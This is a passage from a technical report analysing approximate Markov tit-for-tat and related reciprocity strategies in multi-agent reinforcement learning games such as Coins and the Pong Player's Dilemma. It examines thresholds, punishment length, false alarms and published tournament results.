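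A year earlier, in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter had asked how such firms should choose the trigger. The best trigger depends on how long the punishment lasts and how much output the firms agree to while cooperating, so he chose all three together. It can be best for the firms to agree to more output, and therefore less profit, than a perfectly disciplined cartel would, because each firm then has less to gain by cheating. An amTFT designer doesn't have this option as long as π^C is the policy with the highest joint reward. In principle, a π^C with slightly lower joint reward but fewer chances to steal might do better with a noisy detector.

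Roy Radner studied a related arrangement in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985). An employer can see a worker's results, which depend partly on luck, but not the worker's effort. The employer adds up the results over a review period and penalises the worker if the total falls too far short of what honest effort should produce. Luck averages out over a longer period, so the employer can judge more accurately.

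A small calculation loosely based on these models shows why a judge may have to punish honest partners. Suppose the judge reviews its partner once every 100 scored steps, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. An honest partner's total then has a standard deviation of 1. A partner that steals one coin per review raises its expected total by 1. The judge imposes a fixed loss on any partner whose total exceeds T at the review. To make the theft unprofitable, the loss times the increase in the chance of punishment must be at least the 1 point gained.

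| Threshold | Chance that an honest partner fails | Chance that a thief fails | Loss needed to deter the theft | Average cost to an honest partner per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| T = 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| T = 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |

The last column never reaches zero. With errors of this kind, an honest partner might exceed any threshold that a thief might exceed, so a threat strong enough to deter the thief also causes the honest partner some expected loss.

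On these figures, a high threshold with a severe punishment harms honest partners less than a low threshold with a mild one, but the game limits how severe the punishment can be. In Coins, mutual defection brings each player about 0 points a turn instead of 0.04, so a loss of 2.9 points takes about 73 turns of punishment and a loss of 7.4 takes about 184. A loss of 47 would take almost 1,200 turns, more than twice the average length of a game, so the judge could not carry out the threat behind T = 3. The judge also loses its own gains from cooperation during the turns it spends punishing.

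A fixed loss can also fail to deter repeated theft. At T = 1, a loss of 2.9 deters one theft per review but not three, because the third adds little to a chance of punishment that is already high. Radner's kind of review encourages this, since a partner that knows it has already failed has no reason to hold back for the rest of the review. The amTFT judge avoids both problems by reacting as soon as W passes T and by scaling the punishment to W. But reacting quickly causes more false alarms. In the random-walk example, checking W after every step roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm compared with checking once at the end.

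amTFT can do more about noise than the firms in a cartel, which cannot control the weather in their market. Most of the noise in W comes from the judge's own estimates, and in a game like Coins, where the judge sees every action and can simulate the consequences, more computation reduces it. Any punishment of honest partners in such a game therefore results largely from saving computing time. It becomes unavoidable where the judge cannot see everything its partner does. When a partner steals a coin by mistake, the debit is correct because the partner really has gained a point, but W cannot record that the theft was unintended.

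### The threshold in published work

Lerer and Peysakhovich use T = 1 in their Coins tournament but otherwise describe the trade-off only in general terms. A higher T tolerates more error in the debit but gives "particularly canny partners" an opportunity to cheat. They note that a tiny T combined with an infinite α turns amTFT back into Grim trigger. They call tuning these parameters important but leave a mathematical treatment to others.

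No published experiment seems to test amTFT over a range of thresholds and report both false alarms and exploitation. Stastny and colleagues searched for good settings by hand and with grid searches, which try combinations of values systematically, but their paper does not give the threshold or show how results varied with it. They kept the settings that brought agents closest to the best joint outcome when playing partners from their own training run. If the threshold was among the settings they tuned, this test would have favoured high values, because such partners rarely cheat and a high threshold therefore avoids false alarms with little risk of exploitation.

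The closest experiment to this tested a different strategy. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of tit-for-tat for groups in which help may pass around a circle instead of back and forth between two players. Its agents adjust how much they cooperate by degrees, so there is no threshold to vary. Letting the agents adapt the extra cooperation they offer made them safer against exploitation and gave their partners more reason to cooperate, but slightly reduced the group's total reward. The evidence is thin, with three runs of 500 steps for each setting. The agents in that comparison also received accurate information about who was cooperating, so the experiment tested how they responded to defection, not how well they detected it.

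A useful test of T would need two kinds of partner at every setting. Honest partners from separate training runs would show how often the judge punishes cooperation. The others would be selfish partners trained against that particular judge, with enough games to learn how much they can take without being punished. A partner that plays π^D from the first move is too easy a test, because its debits keep accumulating and soon exceed almost any threshold. A high threshold rewards a partner that defects but keeps its debits just below T.

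## How long to punish, and when cheating stops paying

Once the running total W passes the threshold, the judge has to decide how many turns of π^D to play. If it plays too few, the partner still comes out ahead. If it plays too many, both players lose rewards they could have earned by cooperating. An amTFT judge uses the smallest k for which

V_CC(s) − V_k(s) > α × W

Here s is the state when punishment begins. V_CC(s) is the partner's expected reward from s if both players cooperate throughout, and V_k(s) is its expected reward if both play π^D for k turns and then return to π^C. The left side is the expected reward the partner loses from k turns of punishment. If α is above 1, this loss exceeds the recorded gain.

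The current version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper prints the difference the other way round, as V_k − V_CC. Punishment makes V_k smaller than V_CC, so the printed difference is negative and no k could meet the condition. The pseudocode is also inconsistent, with αT in one line and αW in another. The choice matters little if W has only just passed T, but a single large gain can push W far above T. If T is 1, α is 4 and one action gains the partner 10 points, a punishment based on αT would take away little more than 4 points and leave the partner a net gain of almost 6. A punishment based on αW would take away more than 40 points, and only this version makes cheating unprofitable whatever the size of the gain.

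### Sixty-one turns for one coin

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's results for Coins, a player averages about 68 points over 1,000 steps if both players cooperate and about 2 if both are selfish, so each turn of mutual defection loses a player about 0.066 points. The earlier examples used a rougher rate of 0.04. The calculations from here on use 0.066, and none of them come from the paper. For a partner with a W of 1 and an α of 4, the punishment has to reduce the score by more than 4 points, which takes 61 turns.

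This works only if the judge adds up future rewards without discounting them. At a discount factor of 0.98, a loss of 0.066 points per turn, continued forever, adds up to 0.066 / 0.02, or about 3.3 points. Even endless punishment would fall short of 4 points, so the judge's search for k would never end.

| α, with W = 1 | Turns needed without discounting | Turns needed with a discount factor of 0.98 |
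|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17 | 21 |
| 2 | 31 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 119 |
| 4 | 61 | no number is enough |

A judge that uses undiscounted totals can still deter a partner that discounts. After discounting, the partner loses about 2.3 points from 61 turns of punishment, which is less than the intended 4 but more than the 1 point it gained.

The random ending of the game also shortens the partner's future, though much less. If a game lasts 500 steps on average, it has a 0.2% chance of ending at each step, and the partner loses about 33 points on average from endless punishment. Allowing for the chance that the game ends during the punishment raises k only from 61 to 65.

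### How patience changes the length

The same calculation is easier to follow in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where every round has the same payoffs. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma with asymmetric players*, study a strategy that answers a first defection with m rounds of mutual defection and then lets cooperation resume. Write a for the payoff from mutual cooperation, b for defecting against a cooperator, d for mutual defection and ρ for the defector's discount factor. The defection does not pay if

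b − a ≤ (a − d) × (ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^m)

The left side is the one-off gain, and the right side is the discounted loss over the m punished rounds. In Axelrod's version of the game, the gain is 5 − 3 = 2, and each punished round loses the player 3 − 1 = 2. One round of punishment is enough to offset the gain if the player does not discount. It takes two rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, three at 0.6, and five at 0.51. At 0.5 or below, no punishment is long enough.

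An amTFT agent therefore needs accurate estimates of both its partner's rewards and how heavily the partner discounts future rewards. If the partner discounts them more than the agent assumes, a punishment the agent calculates to be sufficient may still leave the partner better off for having defected.

Parilina and colleagues also find an upper limit on m, because their players know which round is the last. The betrayed player must have enough rounds left after the punishment to prefer cooperating again to defecting until the end. In a 100-round game with Axelrod's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9 for both players, their formula still allows a two-round punishment for a defection in round 95. From round 96 on, no punishment length satisfies both players, and they defect until the end. This problem doesn't arise in Coins because the players don't know when the game will stop.

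### Why cooperation becomes the best reply

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under idealised conditions, a partner facing this kind of agent can do no better than follow π^C. The agent in the theorem punishes any positive debit, so its threshold is effectively zero.

While the judge's strategy stays fixed, the partner faces a single-agent problem whose state consists of the game state and the judge's memory. Suppose the partner plans to play π^C while the judge cooperates and π^D while the judge punishes. The proof checks whether the partner could gain by departing from this plan for one step and then returning to it.

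Suppose the judge is cooperating and the partner takes an action with a positive debit D. The partner gains D, and the judge then imposes a punishment that lowers the partner's payoff by more than αD. Because the punishment starts one step later, this loss is more than δαD when discounted to the time of the action. The partner therefore loses more than it gains as long as α is at least 1/δ, or about 1.02 at a discount factor of 0.98. If the debit is zero or negative, the partner gains nothing and the judge does not react.

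While the judge is punishing, the partner can't gain by departing from π^D, because the theorem assumes that π^D is the partner's best reply to k turns of π^D followed by cooperation.

Checking one-step departures from the plan is enough to rule out longer schemes. If a scheme contains several thefts, the partner follows the plan after the last one, so that theft is a one-step departure and loses points. Removing it improves the scheme and makes the theft before it the last, so the same step can be repeated until no thefts remain. A scheme with endless thefts can't beat the plan either, because discounting makes the distant thefts almost worthless. The partner's best choice is the original plan, and a partner that follows it from the start never sets off a punishment.

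### What the proof takes for granted

The judge must have the exact value of every action and punishment, and it must detect the partner's actions without error. A long enough punishment must also exist in every state. In Coins, with a discount factor of 0.98, such a punishment exists for a theft worth 1 point if α is no more than about 3.3.

The assumption about the best reply is less obvious. The selfish policy comes from training in which both players are selfish for the whole game, but a punished partner can plan for the judge's return to cooperation after k turns. In an invented farming game, a player that faces a permanent thief has no reason to plant anything. If the thief will stop in ten turns, however, the partner can plant crops that ripen on the eleventh. It then loses less than the judge calculated, and may still benefit from its original theft. This should matter little in Coins,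 where a player cannot store up much beyond a good position on the board.

Punishment by π^D also has to make the partner noticeably worse off. In the two-coin version of Coins, two selfish players might continue to collect the Cooperation coin together, since both profit from it, and π^D would then do the partner little harm. Stastny and colleagues instead used a harsher punishment policy, under which the punisher would refuse to step onto the Cooperation coin.

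A harsher policy also reaches the target loss in fewer turns, which helps because Stastny and colleagues used 20-turn rollouts to set the punishment length. In the original Coins, a player lost only about 1.3 points over 20 turns of π^D, so rollouts of that length could not yield a sufficient k for W = 1 and α = 4.

The theorem covers the partner's incentives but not the judge's. In Coins, the judge also loses about 0.066 points on every turn of mutual defection, so after a theft it might do better to keep cooperating than to punish. The threat works because the designer fixed the judge's strategy before the game. If the judge could change its strategy during play, a partner might steal and count on leniency.

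### With a threshold and estimated values

With a positive threshold, the one-step argument breaks down, because the partner can take gains worth up to T without punishment. It still cannot profit by going further, at least if the values are exact and nobody discounts. Suppose that W is exactly T and the partner takes another gain D. The judge makes it lose more than α(T + D) and then resets W to zero, which lets the partner take another T without punishment. Compared with stopping at T, the partner's net result is at best

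D − α(T + D) + T = (1 − α)(T + D)

This is negative for any α above 1. With T = 1 and α = 4, a partner that crosses the threshold with a further theft worth 1 point ends up at least 6 points worse off, even if it uses its new allowance in full. A well-informed partner therefore cannot repeatedly exploit the judge's forgiveness.

Parilina and colleagues accept a similar guarantee in their finite game. They look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a fixed amount ε by deviating. When the values are exact, T is the corresponding limit for a partner of amTFT.

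If the judge has to estimate debits, α also serves as a margin for error. Suppose the judge records only 30% of each gain. After four thefts worth 1 point each, W is 1.2, and with an α of 4 the punishment takes more than 4.8 points from the partner, which exceeds the 4 it gained. In general, the punishment outweighs the gain as long as the judge records more than 1/α of it, which is 25% for an α of 4. If the judge's estimator assigns thefts no value, a larger α cannot help, because W never rises.

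Estimation errors also tend to shorten the punishment if the judge tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with new simulations for each. The judge stops at the first k whose estimated loss exceeds αW, so a chance overestimate can make it accept a k that is too small. An error of 0.1 in each estimate shortens a 61-turn punishment by only a few turns, but the shortfall would be larger with small batches of simulations. The judge could avoid most of this shortfall by estimating the average loss per turn once and dividing αW by that figure.

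### Judging during punishment

The idealised Markov tit-for-tat in the first drafts of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper keeps judging its partner while it punishes, and adds more turns of punishment if the partner steals during that time. An amTFT agent ignores the partner's actions until the punishment is over.

Thefts by the partner during the punishment can be ignored because k already accounts for the expected ones. V_k, which is used to set k, is calculated with both players playing π^D during the punishment. Adding turns for those thefts would count them twice.

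A punishment can last indefinitely if the partner's thefts during it add more turns. When both players are selfish in Coins, each takes one of the other's coins about every 29 turns. If the judge aims only to cancel each gain (α = 1), every theft adds about 15 turns of punishment. That is about half a turn for each turn that passes, so the punishment lasts about twice as long as planned. If α is about 2 or more, the thefts add at least one turn for each turn that passes, and the punishment has no expected end unless the partner stops defending itself and lets the judge take its coins.

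Two idealised judges fare worse because each treats the other's punishment as a new offence, so a single false alarm can lead both to keep extending their punishments. With amTFT, each punishment has a fixed length, and neither judge adds to its total while both are punishing.

Feuds are still possible. Suppose agent A mistakenly punishes agent B for 61 turns. B is cooperating when this begins, so it counts A's thefts and may start its own punishment halfway through. If it does, B is still punishing when A returns to cooperation and starts counting B's thefts. One or two thefts are enough to make A punish again. The feud ends only when one agent finishes its punishment before the other's total passes the threshold.

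### Trying a defector again

Because the judge starts again from zero after each punishment, a persistent defector gets another chance to steal each time.

Suppose T is 1, every theft has a debit of exactly 1, and the thief reaches half of the judge's coins before the judge does. Two thefts take about 59 turns, during which the thief also collects about four coins of its own. W is then 2, so with an α of 4 the judge plays π^D for 122 turns before the cycle starts again.

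Over 1,000 steps the thief earns about 35 points, roughly half of what it would have earned by cooperating. The judge ends up with about −10, but would have earned about 2 by playing π^D throughout. It loses these 12 points by repeatedly offering to cooperate with a partner that never does. Doubling α to 8 would make the punishments longer and the offers rarer, leaving the judge with about −5.

The strategy that Parilina and colleagues study forgives only once. After a second defection by either player, both defect for the rest of the game. This protects a player against a persistent defector, but it suits games in which players can see every defection. A judge with noisy estimates might raise two false alarms against an honest partner, and the second would end cooperation permanently. A designer could choose something in between, such as raising α after each punishment and lowering it again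 after a long spell without alarms. This would also give a partner that learns during the game time to discover that cooperation earns a higher reward.

### The price of a larger multiplier

A larger α makes every mistaken punishment last longer. When W is just above 1, an honest partner loses about 2 points to a false alarm if α is 2, 4 if α is 4, and 8 if α is 8. These figures assume that the partner plays π^D in return, in which case the judge loses just as much.

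A partner that keeps cooperating through the punishment loses about 6 points over 61 turns instead of 4, because the judge takes half of its coins and it takes none in return. The judge earns about 2 points more than it would have by cooperating, so a designer who expected to meet such partners would have little reason to prevent false alarms.

The earlier fishing example shows how much α can matter when neither side is cheating. With an α of 4, the two boats robbed each other's nets for 13 days at a time and averaged about 0.69 fish a day. With an α of 1.1, the robbing would last only 4 days and the average would rise to about 0.93, close to the 1 fish a day that either boat could get by giving up the bay.

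## What the experiments showed

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in 2017 and 2018 with two tournaments, one in Coins and one in the Pong Player's Dilemma. They ran 1,000 matches for each pairing of strategies, drawing the players for each match from separately trained copies of each agent. They trained 18 copies for Pong, but give the number for Coins as 100 in one place and 20 in another.

A thousand matches is a large sample of games but not necessarily of agents. With 18 copies, each copy plays a given role in about 56 matches, so one badly trained copy can noticeably shift the average.

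### Three measures

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each strategy three scores, all in points per match. The first is its average score against itself. The second, *safety*, is its score against a selfish partner minus what a selfish player would have earned against that partner, so zero means the strategy does as well against a defector as it would by defecting. The third is the partner's incentive to cooperate, which is what the partner earns by playing π^C against the strategy minus what it earns by playing π^D.

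These are the results for Coins:

| Strategy | Score with itself | Safety | Partner's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Action-matching Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Action-matching Grim is Grim trigger combined with the detector that treats any unexpected action as a defection.

An agent that always cooperates does well with others like it but is easy to exploit. Two selfish players earn about 2 points each, so a safety of −58 means the cooperator ends up with about −56 against a defector. The defector earns about 109, 41 more than it would have earned by cooperating.

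In Coins, action-matching Grim is safe only because it hardly ever cooperates, which makes it little better than defecting from the first move. When it plays itself, it scores the same as two selfish players do, and a partner that tries to cooperate with it earns about −57.

amTFT is the only strategy in the table that makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. It gives up 5 points with itself compared with unconditional cooperation, and it avoids almost three quarters of the loss that a defector inflicts on an agent that always cooperates. It still does 16 points worse against a defector than a selfish player would, because it keeps offering to cooperate.

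### Do the scores fit the design?

The published settings, T = 1 and α = 4, are enough to estimate how a correctly working judge should have scored against a persistent thief. The paper does not include this calculation.

The thief's 41 extra points against a cooperator suggest that it stole about 41 of the cooperator's 68 coins. The cooperator would then have kept 27 coins and lost 82 points in penalties, for a total of −55, which is close to the −56 implied by its safety score. The thief therefore stole a coin about every 24 turns. (The earlier estimate of its effect on an amTFT judge assumed that it reached only half of the judge's coins first.)

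If each theft has a debit of exactly 1, the second theft triggers punishment after about 49 turns, and the punishment lasts 122 turns. Over 1,000 turns, the judge cooperates with the thief for about 294 turns, defects for the rest, and scores about −15. If each theft has a debit of 1.15, the first theft triggers punishment after about 24 turns, but the punishment lasts only 70 turns, and the judge scores about −13. The tournament score was −14.

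The thief would earn between 30 and 33 points in these two cases. For the incentive to be 33, as reported, a cooperating partner would need to earn between 63 and 66. That is also plausible, since amTFT pairs earned 63 and unconditional cooperators earned 68.

The Coins results indicate what the rule should produce if the judge recognises thefts and values them correctly, but they are less informative about how quickly the judge reacts. A judge that reacts to the first theft and one that waits for the second get nearly the same score, because the punishment is proportional to the running total. The slower judge loses more before it reacts, but it then punishes for longer and gives the thief fewer new chances.

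### Separating the detector from the punishment

amTFT differs from action-matching Grim in two ways. It scores actions by their value to the partner, and it forgives. The table above cannot show which of these differences matters more, but the second draft of the paper includes a strategy that helps. This *value-based Grim* uses amTFT's detector and never forgives.

| Detector | Response | Score with itself in Coins |
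|---|---|---|
| Compares actions | Permanent | 2 |
| Adds up debits | Permanent | 48 |
| Adds up debits | Temporary | 63 |

Replacing the detector while keeping the permanent punishment raises the score by 46 points, and making the punishment temporary adds another 15. On these figures, about three quarters of amTFT's advantage over action-matching Grim comes from how it detects defection.

That share depends on the order of the changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich did not report a strategy that compares actions but punishes only briefly. It would probably have scored more than 2, because it could return to cooperation after each mistake, and forgiveness would then account for more of the improvement. The jump from 2 to 48 is still strong evidence for scoring actions by value, because both Grim strategies punish permanently and differ only in their detectors.

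### What the lost points imply about false alarms

A permanent punishment makes false alarms easier to study, because a single one affects the rest of the match. In Coins, two cooperators earn 68 points each and two selfish players earn 2. When value-based Grim agents played each other, they each earned 20 points less than cooperators. This is about 30% of the 66-point difference, equivalent to spending about 30% of their turns in mutual defection. Even if a false alarm led to defection for a whole match, about 30% of matches or more must have contained one.

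The true share of matches with an alarm was probably higher, because not every alarm comes at the start. If alarms arrive at a constant rate throughout a 1,000-turn match, a loss of 30% corresponds to about 0.77 alarms per 1,000 turns, and about 54% of matches contain at least one. If the running total takes time to reach the threshold, alarms come later and each spoils less of the match, so even more matches must have had one.

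By the same reasoning, action-matching Grim's cooperation with itself can have lasted no more than about 15 turns on average, because its score rounds to the same 2 points that selfish players earn. With value-based scoring, the average wait for an alarm is about 1,300 turns, so by this rough comparison alarms were at least 80 times rarer.

When two amTFT agents play each other, a loss of 5 points each suggests one or two punishments per match in total. A 61-turn punishment lowers the pair's average score by about 4 points if both agents defect throughout, and by about 2.5 if the punished agent keeps cooperating. That is somewhat more punishments than the 0.77 alarms estimated for value-based Grim, possibly because agents that forgive can have several alarms in one match, including when one agent's punishment triggers the other's.

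None of these figures directly measures the false-alarm rate, and some of the alarms may have been correct. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so a cooperative agent occasionally steals a coin by accident, and one theft is enough to reach or nearly reach a threshold of 1. Two cooperators collect about 136 coins between them in a match. If one of those coins went to the wrong player in most matches, accidental thefts alone could explain value-based Grim's lost points, even if the judge estimated every debit perfectly.

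More rollouts would reduce alarms caused by estimation noise, but not those caused by real accidental thefts. To reduce the latter, a designer would have to train π^C for longer, make its choices less random during the game, or raise the threshold enough to tolerate one mistake.

Matches between value-based Grim and an agent that always cooperates would have been easier to interpret, because only one player can punish, but the second draft contains two conflicting cells for this pairing.

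### Pong figures that do not agree

The results for the Pong Player's Dilemma are harder to use because the summary and the full table of pairings disagree. The summary gives amTFT a safety of −1 and an incentive of 2.5, but the scores in the full table give −4 and 0, respectively. The captions of the table's Coins and Pong panels are also swapped.

The difference in safety is fairly small. A conceded goal loses a player 2 points, so −1 is half a goal per match and −4 is two goals. The difference in incentive is more serious. If the summary is correct, a partner earns 2.5 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting. If the full table is correct, the partner earns nothing more by cooperating. In that case amTFT would remove the profit from defecting but give the partner no positive reason to cooperate, so it would not achieve its main aim in this game.

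An incentive of 0 would leave a partner indifferent to defecting. That would still be better than unconditional cooperation, which rewards a defector, but in theory, with α set to 4, a partner should lose about four times what it gains. A result of 0 would suggest that the judge underestimated the debits, reacted late in the match, or used a punishment that harmed the partner less than its rollouts predicted. The match scores don't show which of these happened.

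amTFT's running total should be most useful in Pong, where the gains from cheating are small and delayed. But the better evidence for the detector comes from Coins, where defection is easier to detect.

### Teaching a selfish learner

In the tournaments, each partner's policy was fixed before the match, so a partner playing π^D kept playing it however badly it did. The incentive score therefore shows that the partner would have earned more by cooperating, but not that a selfish agent would discover this.

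In a separate test, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent. In the game Coins, the learner came to cooperate, unlike selfish learners trained with each other. It did not need to know how amTFT works, because amTFT punished stealing enough that the learner came to steal less through ordinary trial and error.

The experiment also tested the detector in a way the tournaments could not. If amTFT's estimates had missed some common kind of theft, training should have reinforced it in the learner. The learner cooperated instead, which suggests that the detector had no large gap that was easy to find.

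This result is weaker evidence about partners that try to stay just below the threshold. If the learner had no memory, like the agents trained by self-play, it could choose to steal more or less often, but not to steal once and then stop. A partner with a memory could learn to do this, though with accurate debits and T = 1 it would gain at most about one coin.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same experiment in Pong, but it failed. If the incentive in Pong really was 0, the failure is expected, since a learner that earns the same either way has no reason to prefer cooperation. Even if the incentive was 2.5, the experiment could have failed for other reasons. A learner has to connect a slightly dangerous shot with a punishment that may not begin until several shots later. It also has to learn to return the ball before it can experience much cooperation. The result leaves no evidence from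 Pong that amTFT can teach a partner to cooperate, though it does not by itself show that the detector missed anything.

### A second team's version

Stastny and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. Agents using their version of amTFT typically cooperated with separately trained partners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins, which supports the original finding that two amTFT agents can sustain cooperation without having trained together.

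Stastny and colleagues did not replicate Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment exactly. They used the immediate-reward debit and a harsher punishment, and they gave their agents a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps. For the coin games, they trained the agents on 4,000 games of 100 steps each, with a discount factor of 0.96, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich used 40,000 games that lasted 500 steps on average. Errors have less time to accumulate in a shorter game, so false alarms are less likely.

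Stastny and colleagues measured only how well agents did with partners trained to cooperate. They reported no matches against a persistent defector, so their results address the first of Lerer and Peysakhovich's three measures but not the other two, safety and incentive. A judge that never punished anyone would also have done well in their Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins matches.

The experiments also included agents trained with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each agent takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other learns. LOLA has no debit or running total, yet its agents also typically cooperated with separately trained partners in both games. In the unequal Bach or Stravinsky game, separately trained LOLA agents often failed to coordinate, just as amTFT agents with different objectives did. Success between cooperators in Coins is therefore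 weak evidence for any particular detector, and the failures in Bach or Stravinsky are not specific to amTFT.

Stastny and colleagues dropped rollouts from the debit because of false alarms, but they do not report how often these alarms happened or how many rollouts they averaged. So it is hard to tell whether Lerer and Peysakhovich's original detector had the same problem or avoided it with larger batches. Stastny and colleagues did provide code for all their experiments, built mostly on the open-source library RLlib, with the settings of each run in parameter files, so someone who wanted to measure the false alarms could start there.

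### Later relatives of amTFT

*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* also scores agents on safety and their partners' incentive to cooperate, but it tests the group version of tit-for-tat described earlier. In five runs of 500 steps, adding tit-for-tat made agents safer than unconditional cooperators and strengthened that incentive.

Ordinary tit-for-tat failed when help could only travel in a circle, for example when the first player could help only the second, the second only the third, and the third only the first. Players could not return help directly because the player who helped them was never the one they could help. The version that tracked cooperation across the whole group cooperated safely. Because amTFT scores one partner in a two-player game, extending it to such groups would require more than keeping a separate total for each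 player.

The 2026 method by Morri and colleagues is a more direct descendant, but it evaluates actions using the agent's own augmented values rather than the partner's rewards. Good results for that method would be stronger evidence for reciprocity in general than for amTFT's way of measuring the partner's gain.

### What the scores leave out

The most useful missing figure is how often amTFT punishes honest partners, which is also one of the easiest to obtain. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to run matches between amTFT and an agent that always cooperates to calculate the partner's incentive, so they could have counted the punishments in those matches. Checking whether a theft preceded each punishment would have separated estimation errors from correctly detected accidents.

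A researcher could easily measure detection delay in matches against a selfish partner by noting the first profitable action and the turn on which punishment began. The delay matters most in Pong, where the shot, the goal and the punishment may be far apart. However, the published scores combine its effect with those of the punishment's length and the number of new chances the judge offers.

No published experiment seems to have run the same matches at several thresholds. Doing so would not require training new policies, because the threshold T affects only when the judge switches between π^C and π^D.

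Training a partner to evade the detector would take much more work. The selfish learner in Coins came close to being such a partner, but in Pong the partner would have to play well already and remember how much it has gained. It could then look for shots whose debits the judge underestimates and use them for as long as the running total stays low.

The amount of computation may be an obstacle. At the earlier illustrative figure of 2 million simulated turns per game, training an evasive partner for 40,000 games would take 80 billion simulated turns. A learned Q-function would need far less computation, but the partner would then learn to evade the network, and its success or failure might not carry over to a judge that uses rollouts.

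## Other ways to judge a partner

This section calls the agent assessing its partner "the judge". An amTFT judge has to see its partner's actions, know its partner's rewards and estimate how the rest of the game would go. Other reciprocal agents avoid some of these requirements by measuring something other than the partner's gain.

### Judging by results

Later in 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer published consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), in which the judge looks only at its own score. On every turn it compares its total reward so far with a threshold. It plays π^C if the total is above the threshold and π^D if it is below. The threshold for turn t is

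threshold = (1 − μ) × L + μ × E

The judge finds L and E by simulating two batches of games up to turn t. L is a low percentile of its total reward when both players cooperate, and E is its average total when it cooperates with a defector. The weight μ sets how lenient the judge is. (The paper calls this weight α, but this report already uses α for amTFT's punishment multiplier.) Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and a μ of 0.05 in their first experiment.

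A rough calculation for Coins, which is not in the paper, illustrates these settings. At the rates in the amTFT tournament, a cooperator has about 34 points after 500 turns with another cooperator and about −28 with a defector. If the score with another cooperator has a standard deviation of 5 due to luck, its 10th percentile is 27.6 and the threshold is 0.95 × 27.6 + 0.05 × (−28), or 24.8. A judge with average luck can then lose about 9 points before it reacts, or three stolen coins at 3 points each. After 1,000 turns it can lose about 15 points, or five coins. An amTFT judge with T = 1 tolerates about one stolen coin however long the game lasts.

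Lowering the percentile or raising μ lowers the threshold, which reduces false alarms but causes the judge to miss more defections. In the Coins example, about 3% of honest games would be below the threshold at turn 500, and more would dip below it at some point. The margin has to allow for luck, differences in starting position, and differences between the partner's version of π^C and the judge's own.

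CCC's punishment has no fixed length, which limits the harm from false alarms. If the judge was unlucky and its partner keeps cooperating, playing π^D earns the judge extra points and soon brings it back above the threshold. A partner that did defect can shorten its punishment by letting the judge earn more, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". With amTFT, this would not shorten the punishment, because the judge fixes its length at the start. But if a CCC judge has been lucky, its partner can take the surplus without being punished.

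The CCC judge also detects spite, which amTFT misses. The spiteful partner described earlier left its own coin on the board in Coins so that no new coins could appear. The judge's total would stop growing while the threshold kept rising. Once the total fell below the threshold, the judge would switch to π^D, take the abandoned coin and restart the game. But it would react the same way to a clumsy partner that was slow to collect its coins.

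Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in the long run CCC earns the full cooperative reward with a cooperator. They also prove that a partner that keeps the judge's average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that every pair of policies has a long-run rate of reward that does not depend on where the game starts. It does not limit how long the judge can take to detect a defector.

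### Pong with a rare, heavy penalty

The effect of that delay depends on how random the rewards are. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared CCC with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma and in a riskier version of the game, using the same three measures as in the amTFT tournaments. In the riskier version, a player who concedes a goal loses 20 points with probability 0.1 instead of always losing 2, so the average loss is the same.

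| Game | Strategy | Score with itself | Safety | Partner's incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC did slightly better on all three measures. In the risky game, it lost about 12 points more to a defector than a selfish player would have, and its partners earned 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating.

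A player that always cooperated in the ordinary game lost about 24 points to a defector, which is the penalty for 12 goals. With the settings given above, and if cooperators almost never concede, the threshold at the end of such a match is 0.05 × (−24), or −1.2. One ordinary goal is enough to take the judge below it. In the risky game, the judge notices nothing until the first penalty, which arrives with the tenth goal on average. In 28% of matches, a defector could score all 12 goals without costing the judge a point. (These figures are not in the paper.)

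amTFT scores a dangerous shot by its expected result as soon as the partner hits it, so it does not have to wait for the penalty. It also has an advantage in this game because a goal still earns the scorer exactly 1 point. Only the loss to the other player has become random, and the debit ignores that loss. If goals had given the scorer 10 points with probability 0.1 and always taken 2 points from the other player, CCC would have been almost unaffected, while amTFT would have needed larger batches of rollouts.

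AmTFT also lost points in the risky game. Two selfish players earned −5.8 each and two amTFT players earned −3.6 each, so the amTFT pairs missed more than half of what they could have gained by cooperating. False alarms are probably the cause, because the simulated partner sometimes concedes a goal itself, and a rare loss of 20 points makes the estimated debits much noisier.

These results also help settle which of the conflicting figures for the original Pong experiment are right. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the same 18 trained pairs of agents. In the ordinary game, the incentive they report is close to the figure in the original summary, while the safety is closer to the figure in the full table. Cooperating with amTFT in Pong was therefore probably better for a partner than defecting, but amTFT was less safe than the summary suggested.

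### When the judge cannot see the partner

CCC is most useful where amTFT cannot work. In Fishery, another game by Peysakhovich and Lerer, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake, and neither can see the other's side. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the agents' combined score is highest if both leave the young fish alone.

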